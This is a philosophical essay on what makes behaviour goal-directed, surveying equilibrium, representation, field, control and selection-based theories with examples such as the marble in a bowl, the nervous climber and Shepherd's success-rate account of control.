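
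Whether the animal is persistent depends on the period we consider. Over a month, it does compensate for drinks, because each dawn it measures any surplus from the day before and sets its organs to remove it. A system that corrects only between attempts can therefore be persistent over many attempts but not over one. A third animal, which removed the same amount of water every day and happened always to drink that amount, would be neither plastic nor persistent. It might reach 90% just as reliably, but Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel would all have grounds for denying that its regulation was goal-directed.

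### A marble in a bowl

Nagel's two tests do not exclude a marble in a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if nudged. A pendulum that gradually comes to rest also passes. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

Nagel refused to count the marble as goal-directed, because nearly every process would then qualify and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that malfunctioning systems would have the wrong goals. If a diseased animal's organs held its blood at 80% water, their goal would be 80%, when we want to say that they are failing to keep it at 90%. Human interest can't be what separates goal-directed systems from the marble, because undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody cares about, and caring where the marble ends up does not give it a goal.

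Nagel's solution was to require the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. He did not make clear which variables he meant, and Bedau works through the possibilities.

A system does not have a goal just because two independent variables govern it. For a small displacement *x*, the force that brings a pendulum back to the middle is roughly (*mg*/*L*)*x*, where *m* is the mass of the bob, *g* the strength of gravity and *L* the pendulum's length. If the bob hangs from a rubber band, *L* changes with the temperature. If the pendulum hangs from a drifting balloon, *g* changes slightly with altitude. Each of these pendulums depends on two independent variables, as most real pendulums do, but neither has a goal.

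Nagel might instead mean that the system needs two independent restoring forces, as the kidneys and muscles seem to provide. But placing a magnet beneath a pendulum's steel bob adds a second restoring force, making the total roughly (*mg*/*L* + *k*)*x*, where *k* depends on the magnet, and this doesn't give the pendulum a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds directly only to the water in the blood.

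On another reading, the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbing forces. This excludes all the pendulums, but it also excludes every goal-directed system that is working properly, because in such a system the response matches the disturbance. Frankfurt excludes a marble in a gutter because the same things explain both its displacement and its return. That reason would also exclude the kidneys' regulation of water, since the kidneys help to explain both how high the water level rises after a drink and why it falls again.

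Nagel later made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the construction of the machine, and not just a law of nature, connects the two. Bedau answers that the same is true of the bowl, because the marble no longer rolls back if someone smashes it.

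The last possibility is that the causal route from disturbance to correction must not be too simple. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a rubber band, a balloon and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a room whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The route is now very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom does nobody any good, not because it is too simple. If an animal had a marble-like organ in a bowl-like cavity that helped it keep its balance, the organ would contribute to a goal, although it moved exactly as the marble does. So would a marble in a bowl that people used to test whether a surface was steady. In Bedau's sense, something is good for an organism if it promotes interests that the organism has independently of what anyone else wants from it.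 Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool above a bath drain, although the whirlpool needs water to continue.

This conclusion is less secure than the criticism that leads to it. Benefit alone cannot be enough, because a river that carries a log to a landing stage does not become goal-directed when someone who is cold finds the log and burns it. Bedau asks only for "an appropriate role for value", and does not say exactly which roles are appropriate. (Theories based on natural selection offer one answer, that the benefit must help to explain why the behaviour exists.)

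Bedau requires value in addition to plasticity and persistence, so his proposal still excludes a system that never corrects for disturbances. But in his example, the marble is equally persistent before and after it becomes an organ, and only the benefit changes. If the benefit is what makes the organ goal-directed, we need a further reason to think that a beneficial system without persistence is not.

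### The missing mouse

Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but there is no mouse. If a goal is a relation to another object, as it is in the 1943 paper, the cat has no goal, because there is no mouse for it to be related to. An alchemist searching for the philosopher's stone would have no goal either. Scheffler also noticed that when a system does not reach its goal, its behaviour may fit several goals equally well, so the cat might be waiting for a bird instead.

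The obvious reply is that the cat's goal depends on what it would do if a mouse appeared. According to Tugby, this reply meets the same difficulties that philosophers later found in defining dispositions such as fragility. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would then lose interest in the mouse. Until that happens, the cat is still waiting for a mouse. Tugby also retells Lowell Nissen's case of someone who has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. The cat and the person both have goals, but they would stop pursuing them as soon as their persistence was tested.

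A system can also show persistence toward something without having it as a goal. As Scheffler pointed out, the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it is not crouching there to get cream.

The claim that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles is hard to make precise without making it trivial. Nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the catch, the claim means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. Tugby therefore suggests taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, one that explains why they would compensate for disturbances rather than consisting in the fact that they would. Compensation would then be evidence of a goal. An agent that would not compensate might still have a goal, as the person at the door does, but we would need some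 other reason to believe it.

### Looking inside the system

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) thinks these problems are a good reason to stop defining goal-directedness by behaviour. His example of a missing object is a salmon whose home stream has dried up. He also points out that people often pursue a goal only briefly before doing something else, or give up when an attempt fails. If we still consider their behaviour goal-directed, that seems to be because they represent a goal, not because they behave much like a system that regulates body temperature.

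The biologist Ernst Mayr had already denied that a goal-directed process must correct for disturbances. On his view, a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there. Negative feedback, which reduces the gap between a system's present state and its goal, makes the process more precise but isn't required, so a reliable process that never corrects could still be goal-directed. Nagel objected that the knee reflex would then count as goal-directed too. Okasha worries instead that genes depend too much on their surroundings for a genome to be a fixed set of instructions.

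He thinks a better candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps produce the process. The representation need not be conscious. A system could compare it with the present state and correct the difference, and Okasha says some goal-directed animal behaviour works this way, though not all. The representation might also start a process that then ran without correction. The dawn-measuring animal could have a goal on this account if something in it represented a level of 90% and helped set the organs.

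Such representations may not exist wherever biologists speak of goals. A tadpole becoming a frog has no obvious representation of its goal, unless its genes represent the adult form. Okasha thinks that if nothing internal unites these cases, we should conclude that they don't form a natural kind. They may be alike only in reminding us of someone with a conscious aim. Whether a system that reliably reaches an outcome was pursuing it would then depend partly on our reaction to the system.

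Okasha also gives an example of how behaviour can mislead us. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach prey they can no longer see, and they seem to survey the route first. On the account he draws from Barrett (2011), they choose each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in view, without planning. Their success does not show what, if anything, they represent.

### Direction from the surroundings

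Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea instead propose a "field theory", in which a goal-directed entity gets its direction from something larger that surrounds it. For an animal, this could be an ecological field that includes food, predators and the climate. A field could explain persistence without inner representation, since an animal that strays is often still within the field and can respond to it again.

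Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, also hold that there is no teleology without the possibility of failure. Most acorns never become oaks, and a lion that caught every gazelle it chased would, they argue, have no need to try. The requirement cannot be that goal-directed systems often fail, because good correction makes failure rare. If the requirement is only that the system could have failed, the woman's unsteered boat meets it, since even in calm water the boat occasionally misses. The possibility of failure therefore doesn't distinguish systems that correct for disturbances from systems that don't.

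The idea of a field distinguishes the dart from the marble more clearly. Once the dart is in the air, nothing around it turns it back towards the board. Its surroundings can direct the throw only before it leaves the hand. The marble stays inside the bowl that brings it back. Since Babcock and McShea apply their theory to purely physical systems as well as organisms, it is hard to see how they could exclude the marble.

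Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, object to the claim that an animal's external field "tells it where to go". The worm *C. elegans* feeds on bacteria, which it finds by smell. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, and the worm approaches them. Some worms later learn to avoid that smell. The bacteria have not changed, so the field alone cannot explain why the worm now moves away from them. Surroundings still matter, but their effect depends on how the animal responds to them.

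### What follows a failure

*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, keeps the requirement of compensation and adds conditions on how behaviour begins and ends. It describes goals as attractors, states that a system tends to move towards from a range of starting points. But being an attractor is not enough to make a state a goal. If it were, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

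The first condition is that the goal must shape how the behaviour starts. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note on the street bends down to pick it up, but she was not walking there in order to find it. The agent must also be able to compensate for disturbances such as wind during the behaviour, or change its strategy if something blocks the way.

How the agent responds to success or failure also matters. It should move on after a success. After a failure, it may try again with an adjustment, try something else, or abandon the goal for another that fits its wider goals. Blind repetition counts against having a goal, as when a soldier in shock keeps pulling the trigger of an empty machine gun. Repeated knocking on a door is different, because it can take several knocks to get someone's attention.

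Only the start has to happen as described. The agent need not meet a disturbance or fail, but it must be able to respond if it does. In Barandiaran and Rama's view, a dependable system that would do nothing differently in those cases therefore isn't acting for a goal, because conditions fixed beforehand wholly determine what it does. They also say that compensation is not sufficient, since a robot that stops after completing its task may be indifferent to having completed it, whereas an agent's goals are part of a network of activities that it has to maintain.

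We can describe the same behaviour on different timescales. A player cannot steer a dart in flight, but she can compensate for error over a series of throws by adjusting each new throw. The requirement to compensate for disturbances therefore excludes an agent that never corrects its behaviour, but not necessarily one that cannot correct a single movement.

The main example is an error that Jean Piaget found in infants aged 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it there at least three times in a row. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. The infant had found the toy every time until then, but did not adjust its reach when the toy moved.

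Barandiaran and Rama still regard the infant as goal-directed. They explain the error as a failure to coordinate a well-practised movement with the goal of finding the toy. Infants do significantly better on the B trials if they search standing up instead of sitting, which suggests that they do not simply lack the ability to adjust. One failure to adjust is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no goal, because something about the situation may be preventing the adjustment.

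### Mistakes without feedback

Hill and colleagues are more favourable to systems that do not correct for disturbances. They think the common feature of goal-directed activities is that they can go right or wrong, for example by starting when they should not, stopping too late, or being too weak. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues say in *Biological Mistakes* that organisms make mistakes but atoms and inorganic molecules don't. This excludes the marble without any condition about independent forces, because a marble that sticks halfway down the bowl has not got anything wrong.

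Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that help to start a clot, detect injuries indirectly. A receptor on the platelet responds to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injuries expose. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. Platelets can also meet the marker on a fatty plaque in an artery, where there is no injury. They respond to it as usual, and the clot may block the artery. Clotting there is a mistake, even though the platelets' response to the marker is normal.

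Clotting can be mistaken even if nothing checks whether it is achieving its goal. Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that feedback about the clot's effectiveness stops the process, though they do not rule it out. Similarly, a bird building a nest may correct departures from an internal standard for nests, but it can't wait to see whether its chicks survive and adjust the nest in response. On their account, then, a process can be goal-directed without correcting for failure to produce the outcome that gives it its purpose.

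Markers also make systems that correct their behaviour look less different from systems that don't. An animal stops eating in response to markers such as a stretched stomach, because food takes hours to nourish its tissues and it would eat far too much if it waited for that to happen. If a stretched stomach were the only marker, an animal that filled up on indigestible bulk would stop eating and be left undernourished. It would be correcting its behaviour in response to the marker, but would do nothing about its lack of nourishment.

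It is hard to say what makes something a mistake. We can call the clot in the artery a mistake because we already think that clotting is for preventing blood loss. Hill and colleagues discuss a similar problem that critics raised for Nagel. When the immune system attacks the body's own cells, its behaviour suggests that its goal is to destroy them. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, but the system cannot distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those of an infection. This describes autoimmune disease sensibly, but it uses the goal to identify the mistake, so we can't also use the possibility of mistakes to identify the goal. Hill and colleagues start instead from goals that contribute to survival, which they think nobody disputes.

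A mistake also does not have to be the animal's own. Blood clotting, like passive breathing, happens in an animal, so a standard of correctness may show that the process is directed at an outcome without showing that the animal is acting for that outcome.

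## The view that an aim and dependable success are enough

Several philosophers think that processes like blood clotting differ from action because nobody's aim explains them. On their view, an agent controls an outcome if she aims at it and her aim leads to it dependably enough that her success isn't luck. Nothing has to check the behaviour against the outcome along the way. Kelley avoids calling the actions she studies "goal-directed", partly because the phrase suggests a feedback mechanism, which she does not think they need.

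These theories have to deal with causal deviance, in which an intention causes the intended result, but in a way that does not seem to count as the agent's action. Di Nucci thinks the problem justifies giving up causal theories in favour of guidance. Anyone who wants to do without guidance therefore needs another way to tell deviant cases from ordinary ones.

### The nervous climber

In Davidson's best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding his partner on a rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him and make him lose his grip. They are also a reason for letting go, but he does not let go intentionally. Bill Brewer argues that although the climber has a reason to let go, the fact that it is a reason for letting go plays no part in causing him to do so.

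Requiring an intention as well as a belief and a desire does not help because, as Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, the climber might lose control of his hands after forming the intention to let go. Another idea is that a result is deviant when it comes about in an unplanned way. The man whose missed shot stampeded the pigs, for example, had planned for a bullet to kill his enemy. Keil objects that nothing ever happens exactly as planned, and that plans leave out so much detail that an unexpected event often contradicts no part of them.

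Alvin Goldman suggested leaving it to neurophysiologists to say how intentions normally cause movements. Keil doubts that they could help, because nothing has malfunctioned in the climber's reasoning and a deviant chain breaks no law of nature. Davidson himself says in the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) that he once looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action, but later concluded that nobody can define the power to act freely without using the notion of intention.

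### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

Christopher Peacocke (1979) answers that the intention must explain the movement "differentially". As Shepherd (2021) describes it in *The Shape of Agency*, this requires a one-to-one function from what the agent intends to what she does, so that each different intention would have produced a different movement. Someone who reaches 30 centimetres for a cup would have reached 35 if she had intended to. The climber seems to fail this test, because the same shaking would have loosened his grip in the same way if he had intended to open his hand slowly, or one finger at a time.

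Scott Sehon's counterexample is a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. His arm might well have moved at 70 even if he had tried for 69 or 71, but he still moved it intentionally. John Bishop (1989) requires only that the behaviour would have differed correspondingly over a wide enough range of differences in what the agent intends. Kelley calls this content sensitivity, meaning that if the agent had aimed at something slightly different, the behaviour would have matched that aim instead. The pitcher can meet Bishop's requirement if he would have thrown more slowly when trying for 50.

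Erasmus Mayr thinks loosening the requirement does not solve the problem. He imagines a man who can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, and another who lacks the ability but whose attempt makes his ears move by some deviant route. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and nothing else about the movement depends on what the man intended. So sensitivity to the intention doesn't explain why only the man with the ability is acting.

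Peacocke himself recognised that sensitivity was not sufficient. He imagines a neurophysiologist who reads an intention from a patient's brain and stimulates the nerves to the muscles, producing exactly the movement the patient intended. The movement is sensitive to the intention, but Peacocke denies that it is the patient's action, because agents have to originate their own actions. He therefore adds that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions.

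*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls this exclusion arbitrary, citing an example from Bishop. An assistant holds together two wires that connect a patient's nerves to his muscles. The causal chain runs through the assistant's intentional action, but it is hard to deny that the patient moves his own arm.

According to Bishop, the cases differ because the assistant leaves the patient in control, whereas the neurophysiologist takes control away by receiving the information about how the movement is going. He therefore requires that any feedback go to the agent's own central mental processes, "if to anyone's". This restricts where feedback may go but doesn't require that there be any, so a movement without feedback can still be an action if the agent's intention causes it in a sensitive way.

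*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the information back to the patient. If a movement can still be the patient's action when someone else carries the signals from his brain to his muscles, it is hard to see why someone else could not also carry the feedback to him. The patient would then receive the feedback, but the original reason for denying that he acts would remain.

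Movements without feedback make the difficulty worse. Suppose the neurophysiologist stimulates the nerves in one short burst, and nobody receives any information in time to affect the movement. Bishop's restriction on feedback doesn't exclude this case, so Bishop's account implies that the patient acts. But if Peacocke is right about the original patient, it would be strange if the movement became the patient's action just because the neurophysiologist was no longer monitoring it. Bishop needs a different explanation of what is wrong with the case.

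### Control as a success rate

When someone does something that looks lucky, we wonder whether she could do it again. Shepherd builds his theory on this thought. He begins with "plan-states", which are mental states that represent something as to be done, help bring it about, and belong to the agent rather than one of her subsystems. Intentions are the obvious example, though urges may count too. A plan can be a single step or a long sequence with fallback options. An agent's behaviour succeeds to the extent that it matches the plan.

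Matching the plan is not enough for control, as Shepherd shows with Frankie, a hopeless batter. At practice, when his coach puts the ball on a stand, Frankie hits the stand more often than the ball. After watching a film about believing in oneself, he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard, and hits one. His intention caused exactly what he intended, but he would almost certainly have missed if the pitch had been an inch higher or a mile an hour faster.

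Shepherd therefore measures an agent's control by her success rate across a set of circumstances in which the plan-state helps cause her behaviour. How much control she has depends on what she has to achieve. If Bill intends to hit the bullseye in 100 circumstances and hits it in 11, his control over hitting it is 0.11. He also gets the dart within 1 inch of the bullseye 46 times and within 5 inches 82 times, so his control over getting it that close is 0.46 and 0.82 respectively.

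We also have to specify the set of circumstances, which Shepherd requires to be "well selected". It must be large enough that adding more cases would make no real difference to the success rate, and whoever selects it must specify what stays the same and what varies, and sometimes by how much. The definition doesn't mention feedback. Bill can have control over where a dart lands even though he cannot steer it once he has let go.

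This gives Shepherd a way to explain deviance. On his account, a plan-state causes behaviour non-deviantly if the behaviour matches the plan about as well as the agent's behaviour normally does in circumstances of that type, and if the causal route produces a match that good often enough when it operates. Frankie's home run fails this test because swinging blindly hardly ever produces one. Mayr's man who cannot wiggle his ears fails it because he could not repeat his success. The pitcher is no problem for the account, since Shepherd asks only how often an agent succeeds with the plan he has, and does not require a different movement for every plan.

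For the same reason, Shepherd rejects Bishop's condition as a requirement on control. An agent might be able to carry out her plan in many kinds of circumstances but be unable to carry out even a slightly different plan. Shepherd thinks that she can still exercise control as long as she sticks to her plan.

### Easy, rare and strange success

Cases where success is very easy are awkward for a theory based on success rates. Suppose the climber's grip is so loose that he will drop his partner if he breathes in too heavily or looks down. Shepherd first replies that if the climber planned to let go in a particular way, trembling may not match the plan. Shepherd then removes this complication by imagining an angel balanced on the head of a pin. The angel's intentions produce random movements, but any movement will make it fall, and it intends only to fall. Shepherd accepts that whatever the angel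 then does is non-deviantly caused, because every movement it could make dependably leads to success.

This is harder to accept than he suggests. If the angel had intended to stay on the pin, that intention would also have produced a random movement, and the angel would have fallen. Bishop's condition excludes the angel for this reason. When Shepherd introduces plan-states, he also says that they should move the agent towards the goal partly because their content sets out a way to get there. It is not clear that the angel's intention does this, since any other intention would have worked as well.

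Rare success raises the opposite problem. Suppose an agent succeeds only 4% of the time, and the causal route is the same whether she succeeds or fails. Shepherd says both the successes and the failures are non-deviant, though each success is partly luck. Sometimes the best an agent can do is give herself a chance. His verdict seems right, but it fits his definition only if succeeding 4% of the time is often enough, or if the agent non-deviantly achieves something less than full success, such as a good attempt.

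Shepherd also considers a basketball player whose shots keep bouncing on the rim in unexpected ways and then dropping in. He sees nothing deviant about this, because the strangeness of a route to success doesn't matter if the route is dependable in the circumstances.

### Kelley's three conditions

Kelley's theory is about actions that succeed by the agent's own standards. She holds that a movement is an action if the agent controls it, and that control requires an aim, success that is not accidental, and the right explanation of that success.

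Kelley uses two basketball players to distinguish two ways success can be non-accidental. One player can make a free throw when the air is colder, when she is a bit more tired, and indoors or outdoors. Her success is circumstantially robust, because she would still have succeeded if the circumstances had been slightly different. The other player needs very precise circumstances, but given those, she can make whatever kind of free throw she chooses, whether straight through the net, off the backboard, or off the front of the rim. Her success is content sensitive. Kelley thinks both players have significant control, so her modal condition requires only enough true statements of either kind about what would have happened if the circumstances or the aim had been slightly different.

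Her condition on explanation excludes a person whose digestion would have gone on in the same way without the aim. It also has to exclude a subtler case like Peacocke's. A patient intends to kick his leg. A doctor who can read minds decides to fulfil the intention and taps the patient's knee with a hammer. The doctor is so skilful that he would have produced the kick despite many obstacles. The patient has the aim, the kick is robust, and his aim helps to explain it, but he does not control the kick.

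Kelley concludes that the explanation must either consist mostly of facts about the agent's own mind and body, or involve something outside him that he uses as a means. If the patient had known about the doctor and intended to kick by way of the hammer, he and the doctor would both have controlled the kick. This condition is less arbitrary than Peacocke's exclusion, since we often act through other people, as when we post a letter. But it is not obvious what the condition implies about the patient whose assistant holds the wires. If he does not know about the assistant, he isn't using her as a means, so Kelley would have to say that the explanation is still internal enough because the wires are such a small part of it.

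Kelley considers three objections, one for each condition. Some people think a simple organism can act without representing anything. She grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that it is unclear how an agent could set a standard for its own success without a representation of its own.

The objection to Kelley's modal condition uses an intervener like Frankfurt's Black. A woman raises her arm, but the intervener would have stopped her if anything had been even slightly different. Kelley replies that we should also consider circumstances without the intervener, in which the woman would still have succeeded. Kelley's critic can then remove the intervener and suppose that almost any change would have led to failure. Kelley doubts that the woman's aim explains her movement in that case, because explanations usually imply something about what would have happened otherwise. This reply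 is reasonable, but it supports only a very weak modal condition, because an aim can explain a success that was mostly luck.

The last objection is that nobody can kick by way of somebody else's action. Kelley asks us to imagine watching Venita kick a football into a net, and then learning that she moves her leg with a remote control. We would still think she had kicked the ball, and that we had learned something about how she did it. The same seems true if someone else has to approve every button she presses.

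Kelley counts a side effect that an agent foresees but does not intend as one of his aims. On her theory, a bomber who expects his attack on an ammunition plant to kill civilians therefore performs the action of killing them. That may be right, but he does not bomb the plant in order to kill them. So control in her sense is not enough for acting for a goal unless we restrict aims to what the agent is trying to bring about.

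### The two boats again

To apply these theories to the model boats, suppose that the woman who releases one and the man who steers the other both aim to get their boats to the landing stage. On Shepherd's measure, the woman in calm water has as much control as the man in rough water, since both succeed 99.99% of the time. In rough water she has much less, because she succeeds only 38% of the time. Her inability to steer matters on this measure only because it affects how often she succeeds.

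Kelley's distinction shows more precisely what steering adds. Let *a* be the point at which the sender aims and *d* the distance the water would push an unsteered boat to one side. The released boat lands at *a* + *d*. The steered boat lands at *a* + *d*/8, because steering leaves an eighth of the drift. If either sender had aimed one metre further left and the drift had been the same, the boat would have landed one metre further left. The two boats are therefore equally content sensitive. But the steered boat can still reach the stage with eight times as much drift. Steering makes success more robust without making it any more sensitive to what the sender wants. (It would also let the man change his mind on the way, which is a separate advantage.)

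On Kelley's theory, the woman controls the boat's arrival in calm water, and the man has more control than she does. The explanation includes facts about the river, but she uses the river as a means. She would use it even more if she put her boat into the current that always carries the log to the stage. Her success would be very robust, though not content sensitive, since the boat would reach the stage wherever she pointed it. Someone who merely stood on the bank hoping the log would arrive would control nothing.

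Even so, the woman's success rate does not determine what she is acting for. In rough water she usually misses, but she still launches the boat to get it to the stage. Frankie swings to hit a home run, although he has almost no control over whether he hits one. Kelley similarly treats a missed free throw as an action of attempting a free throw. Dependable success therefore matters to whether an agent controls an outcome, but her aim determines whether she acts for it. This makes the case against requiring correction stronger than the view's title suggests, because an agent whose aim produces her behaviour in the right way can be acting for a goal even when she is neither dependable nor able to correct anything.

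### Whether robustness brings correction back

A supporter of Frankfurt might reply that these theories still tacitly rely on guidance. Success is robust if it would have survived disturbances, and the obvious way to ensure that is to correct for them. Kelley herself describes Frankfurt's theory as picking out one form of control, in which a compensating mechanism makes success robust.

But correction during the movement is only one source of robustness. A basketball hoop is nearly twice as wide as the ball, so many small errors make no difference. A player who feels tired can push a little harder before she lets go. Her free throw can still go in despite colder air and tired arms, although she cannot touch the ball once it is in flight. The woman's boat is robust in calm water because the stage leaves room for 2 metres of drift.

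These substitutes cannot save a free throw from a strong gust after the ball has left the player's hand, or the released boat from a hard shove halfway down the river. If control required agents to succeed despite large, unforeseeable disturbances, they would usually need to correct their behaviour while it was under way. Kelley avoids this by considering only "sufficiently small" differences, and Shepherd by letting the set of circumstances vary. The reply to Frankfurt therefore depends on whether there are good reasons to exclude large disturbances.

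### Who selects the circumstances

Suppose the river is calm nine days in ten and rough on the tenth. Over all days, the woman's success rate is about 94%, lower than on calm days and much higher than on rough days. She might launch her boat exactly the same way each time.

Shepherd accepts this consequence. He allows that an agent's control over the same goal might be 0.8 across one well-selected set of circumstances, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. He does not think any of these is her real level of control, and he warns that averaging them may hide what explains the differences. The choice of set depends partly on what we want to know, so a coach and a doctor might reasonably ask about different circumstances.

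To judge whether an agent exercised control on a particular occasion, Shepherd restricts which circumstances we can consider. We have to start from the agent's actual situation, include everything relevant about it, and then ask how such a situation might vary. Otherwise, the answer can depend on which facts we hold fixed. In Shepherd's example, Tormund is anxious but well rested. He does badly across similar circumstances in which he is just as anxious, but well across those in which he is just as rested, so holding only one of these facts fixed gives the opposite answer from holding only the other.

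This helps with Tormund but does not completely solve the problem. The woman is on a calm river, but she is also on a river that is sometimes rough. We still have to decide whether rough water is a way her situation might have varied or a different type of situation. For a gradable notion like control, this may be no worse than having to decide what counts as a tall person. It would be much worse if the choice determined whether she acted for a goal at all, since that does not seem to depend on what anybody else wants to know. Keeping her aim separate from her success rate avoids this result, but then her success rate cannot be what makes her an agent who acts for a goal.

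### Whether the climber has a little control

Most philosophers treat the nervous climber as having no control over dropping his partner. Kelley thinks he has a little, because he intended to drop him and would have become nervous and done so in a range of similar circumstances. If he had intended not to drop him, he would not have done so. The explanation for the drop also lies entirely within his own mind and body. Kelley adds that he did not control when it happened, and that he may have too little control for it to count as an action. For anyone still unconvinced, she offers to require "the right sort of facts" about the agent's mind and body, but she does not say which facts these are.

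Kelley's appeal to degrees would work if the climber's only problem were that his success was not dependable enough. But suppose his nerves are so predictable that whenever he intends to drop someone, his hands shake until he does, whatever the weather and however strong his grip. His success is now extremely robust, so on Kelley's account he should have gained a good deal of control, yet he does not seem to have gained any. Shepherd's definition of non-deviant causation has the same difficulty if the climber plans simply to make his partner fall, because the causal route through his nerves reliably produces what he planned.

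The climber would gain control if he knew about his nervousness and exploited it, for instance by picturing the fall to make his hands shake. Kelley requires this kind of use when an agent relies on something outside his body, like the doctor with the hammer. The climber's case suggests that it sometimes matters inside the body too. But it cannot be a general requirement, because people raise their arms without intending to use their nerves as a means, and many do not know which nerves are involved.

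A better explanation is that the climber's intention does not direct his hands. The thought of dropping his partner could have made them shake just as badly if he had been terrified of doing it. The woman, by contrast, points the boat at the stage because she intends it to go there, and a fear of its arriving there would not have made her point it that way. This explanation is close to what Peacocke and Bishop were looking for, though it does not give the exact definition that Davidson thought impossible.

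It also does not require correction. We can add correction to the climber's case, and the drop will still not be his action. Suppose the sight of his partner still hanging there upsets him more and more, so that his hands shake harder the longer he holds on. The shaking now responds to the fact that the man has not fallen, and it continues until he does.

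## The view that selection or learning gives behaviour its goal

Some philosophers judge whether behaviour is directed at an outcome by asking why it occurs, rather than what would happen if it went wrong. On this view, even a completely inflexible routine has a goal, as long as the results of similar behaviour in the past explain why the routine exists. The nervous climber's shaking makes his partner fall, but they think it has no goal because that effect does not explain why his hands shake.

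### Taylor's and Wright's formulas

Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), held that behaviour is directed at a goal if it occurs because the goal requires it. Larry Wright revised this idea in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). In his version, S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The two proposals are similar enough that Koons (1998) attributes this formula to both philosophers. But Wright's wording is easier to satisfy, because a goal rarely requires one particular behaviour. Someone who wants to cross a river, for example, can usually swim or take the bridge.

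The formula gives sensible answers in several familiar cases. The river carries the log to the landing stage and a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but neither movement happens because it tends to produce that result. The woman with the model boat does point it as she does because boats pointed that way tend to reach the stage. The formula does not require anyone to correct the boat's course afterwards.

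On Taylor's account, we expect an animal that has eating as its goal to kill when killing will get it food and to climb when climbing will. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, qualifies this by requiring that the animal have the information that the behaviour will work, because no animal always does what would achieve its goal. If Bennett decided to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, it would not do so unless it somehow learned of the arrangement.

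The formula can also sound as if a future outcome causes a present movement. Tugby replies in *Teleology* that such explanations do not imply that the outcome ever happens. A knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and an event that never happens cannot cause anything.

Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, thinks Wright has not removed the threat of backward causation from explanations of animal behaviour. He also denies that Wright's formula describes what people do intentionally. For example, a woman who flicks a switch to light a room does it because she believes it will work, and her belief has the same effect even if the bulb has gone and flicking the switch no longer tends to light the room. Nissen adds that the formula cannot handle impossible goals, such as the alchemist's, because no behaviour tends to bring them about.

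In people, then, aims and beliefs seem to explain the behaviour that Wright explains by tendencies. For animals without such states, we need to know how a behaviour's tendency to produce a result could cause that behaviour. Natural selection and learning are the obvious candidates.

### Selected functions

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains the functions of traits by their history. Roughly, a trait's function is to do something if the trait is a copy of earlier ones that did it, and their doing it helps explain why there are copies. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive to have offspring with hearts. The same explanation works for inherited behaviour. Past outcomes explain the behaviour, so a future outcome doesn't have to cause it.

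Selection can correct behaviour that no individual corrects. Suppose, for example, that frogs inherit one of two tongue strikes, and no frog can adjust its strike mid-strike or improve it with practice. One strike catches the fly 50% of the time and the other 60%, and frogs leave offspring in proportion to the flies they catch. In each generation, the ratio of better strikers to worse ones grows by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. If only one frog in 1,000 has the better strike at first, the ratio after 50 generations is 1.2⁵⁰ ÷ 999, or about 9.1, which means about 90% of the frogs have the better strike.

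On Millikan's account, a trait can have a function that it hardly ever performs. The function of sperm cells is to fertilise an egg, but nearly all of them fail. A low success rate therefore does not show that behaviour has no goal. The account also lets us distinguish a trait that fails to perform its function from one that never had one, which is difficult if we consider only how the trait behaves now.

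Copying matters because Wright's ideas are too permissive without it. He gave a similar formula for functions, in which a thing's function is whatever result explains why it is there. Christopher Boorse objected with the case of a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas and passes out from the gas before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but knocking people out is not its function. Millikan can agree that it has no such function, because the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks that knocked people out.

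### Learning in one lifetime

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gives learning the role that selection has in Millikan's account. He distinguishes what triggers a movement from what caused the trigger to have that effect. If a rat presses a lever whenever a light comes on, the light triggers the press. But the light has this effect only because pressing the lever when the light was on brought food in the past. The rat presses because pressing tends to produce food, as Wright's formula requires, and the relevant results are part of the rat's own history.

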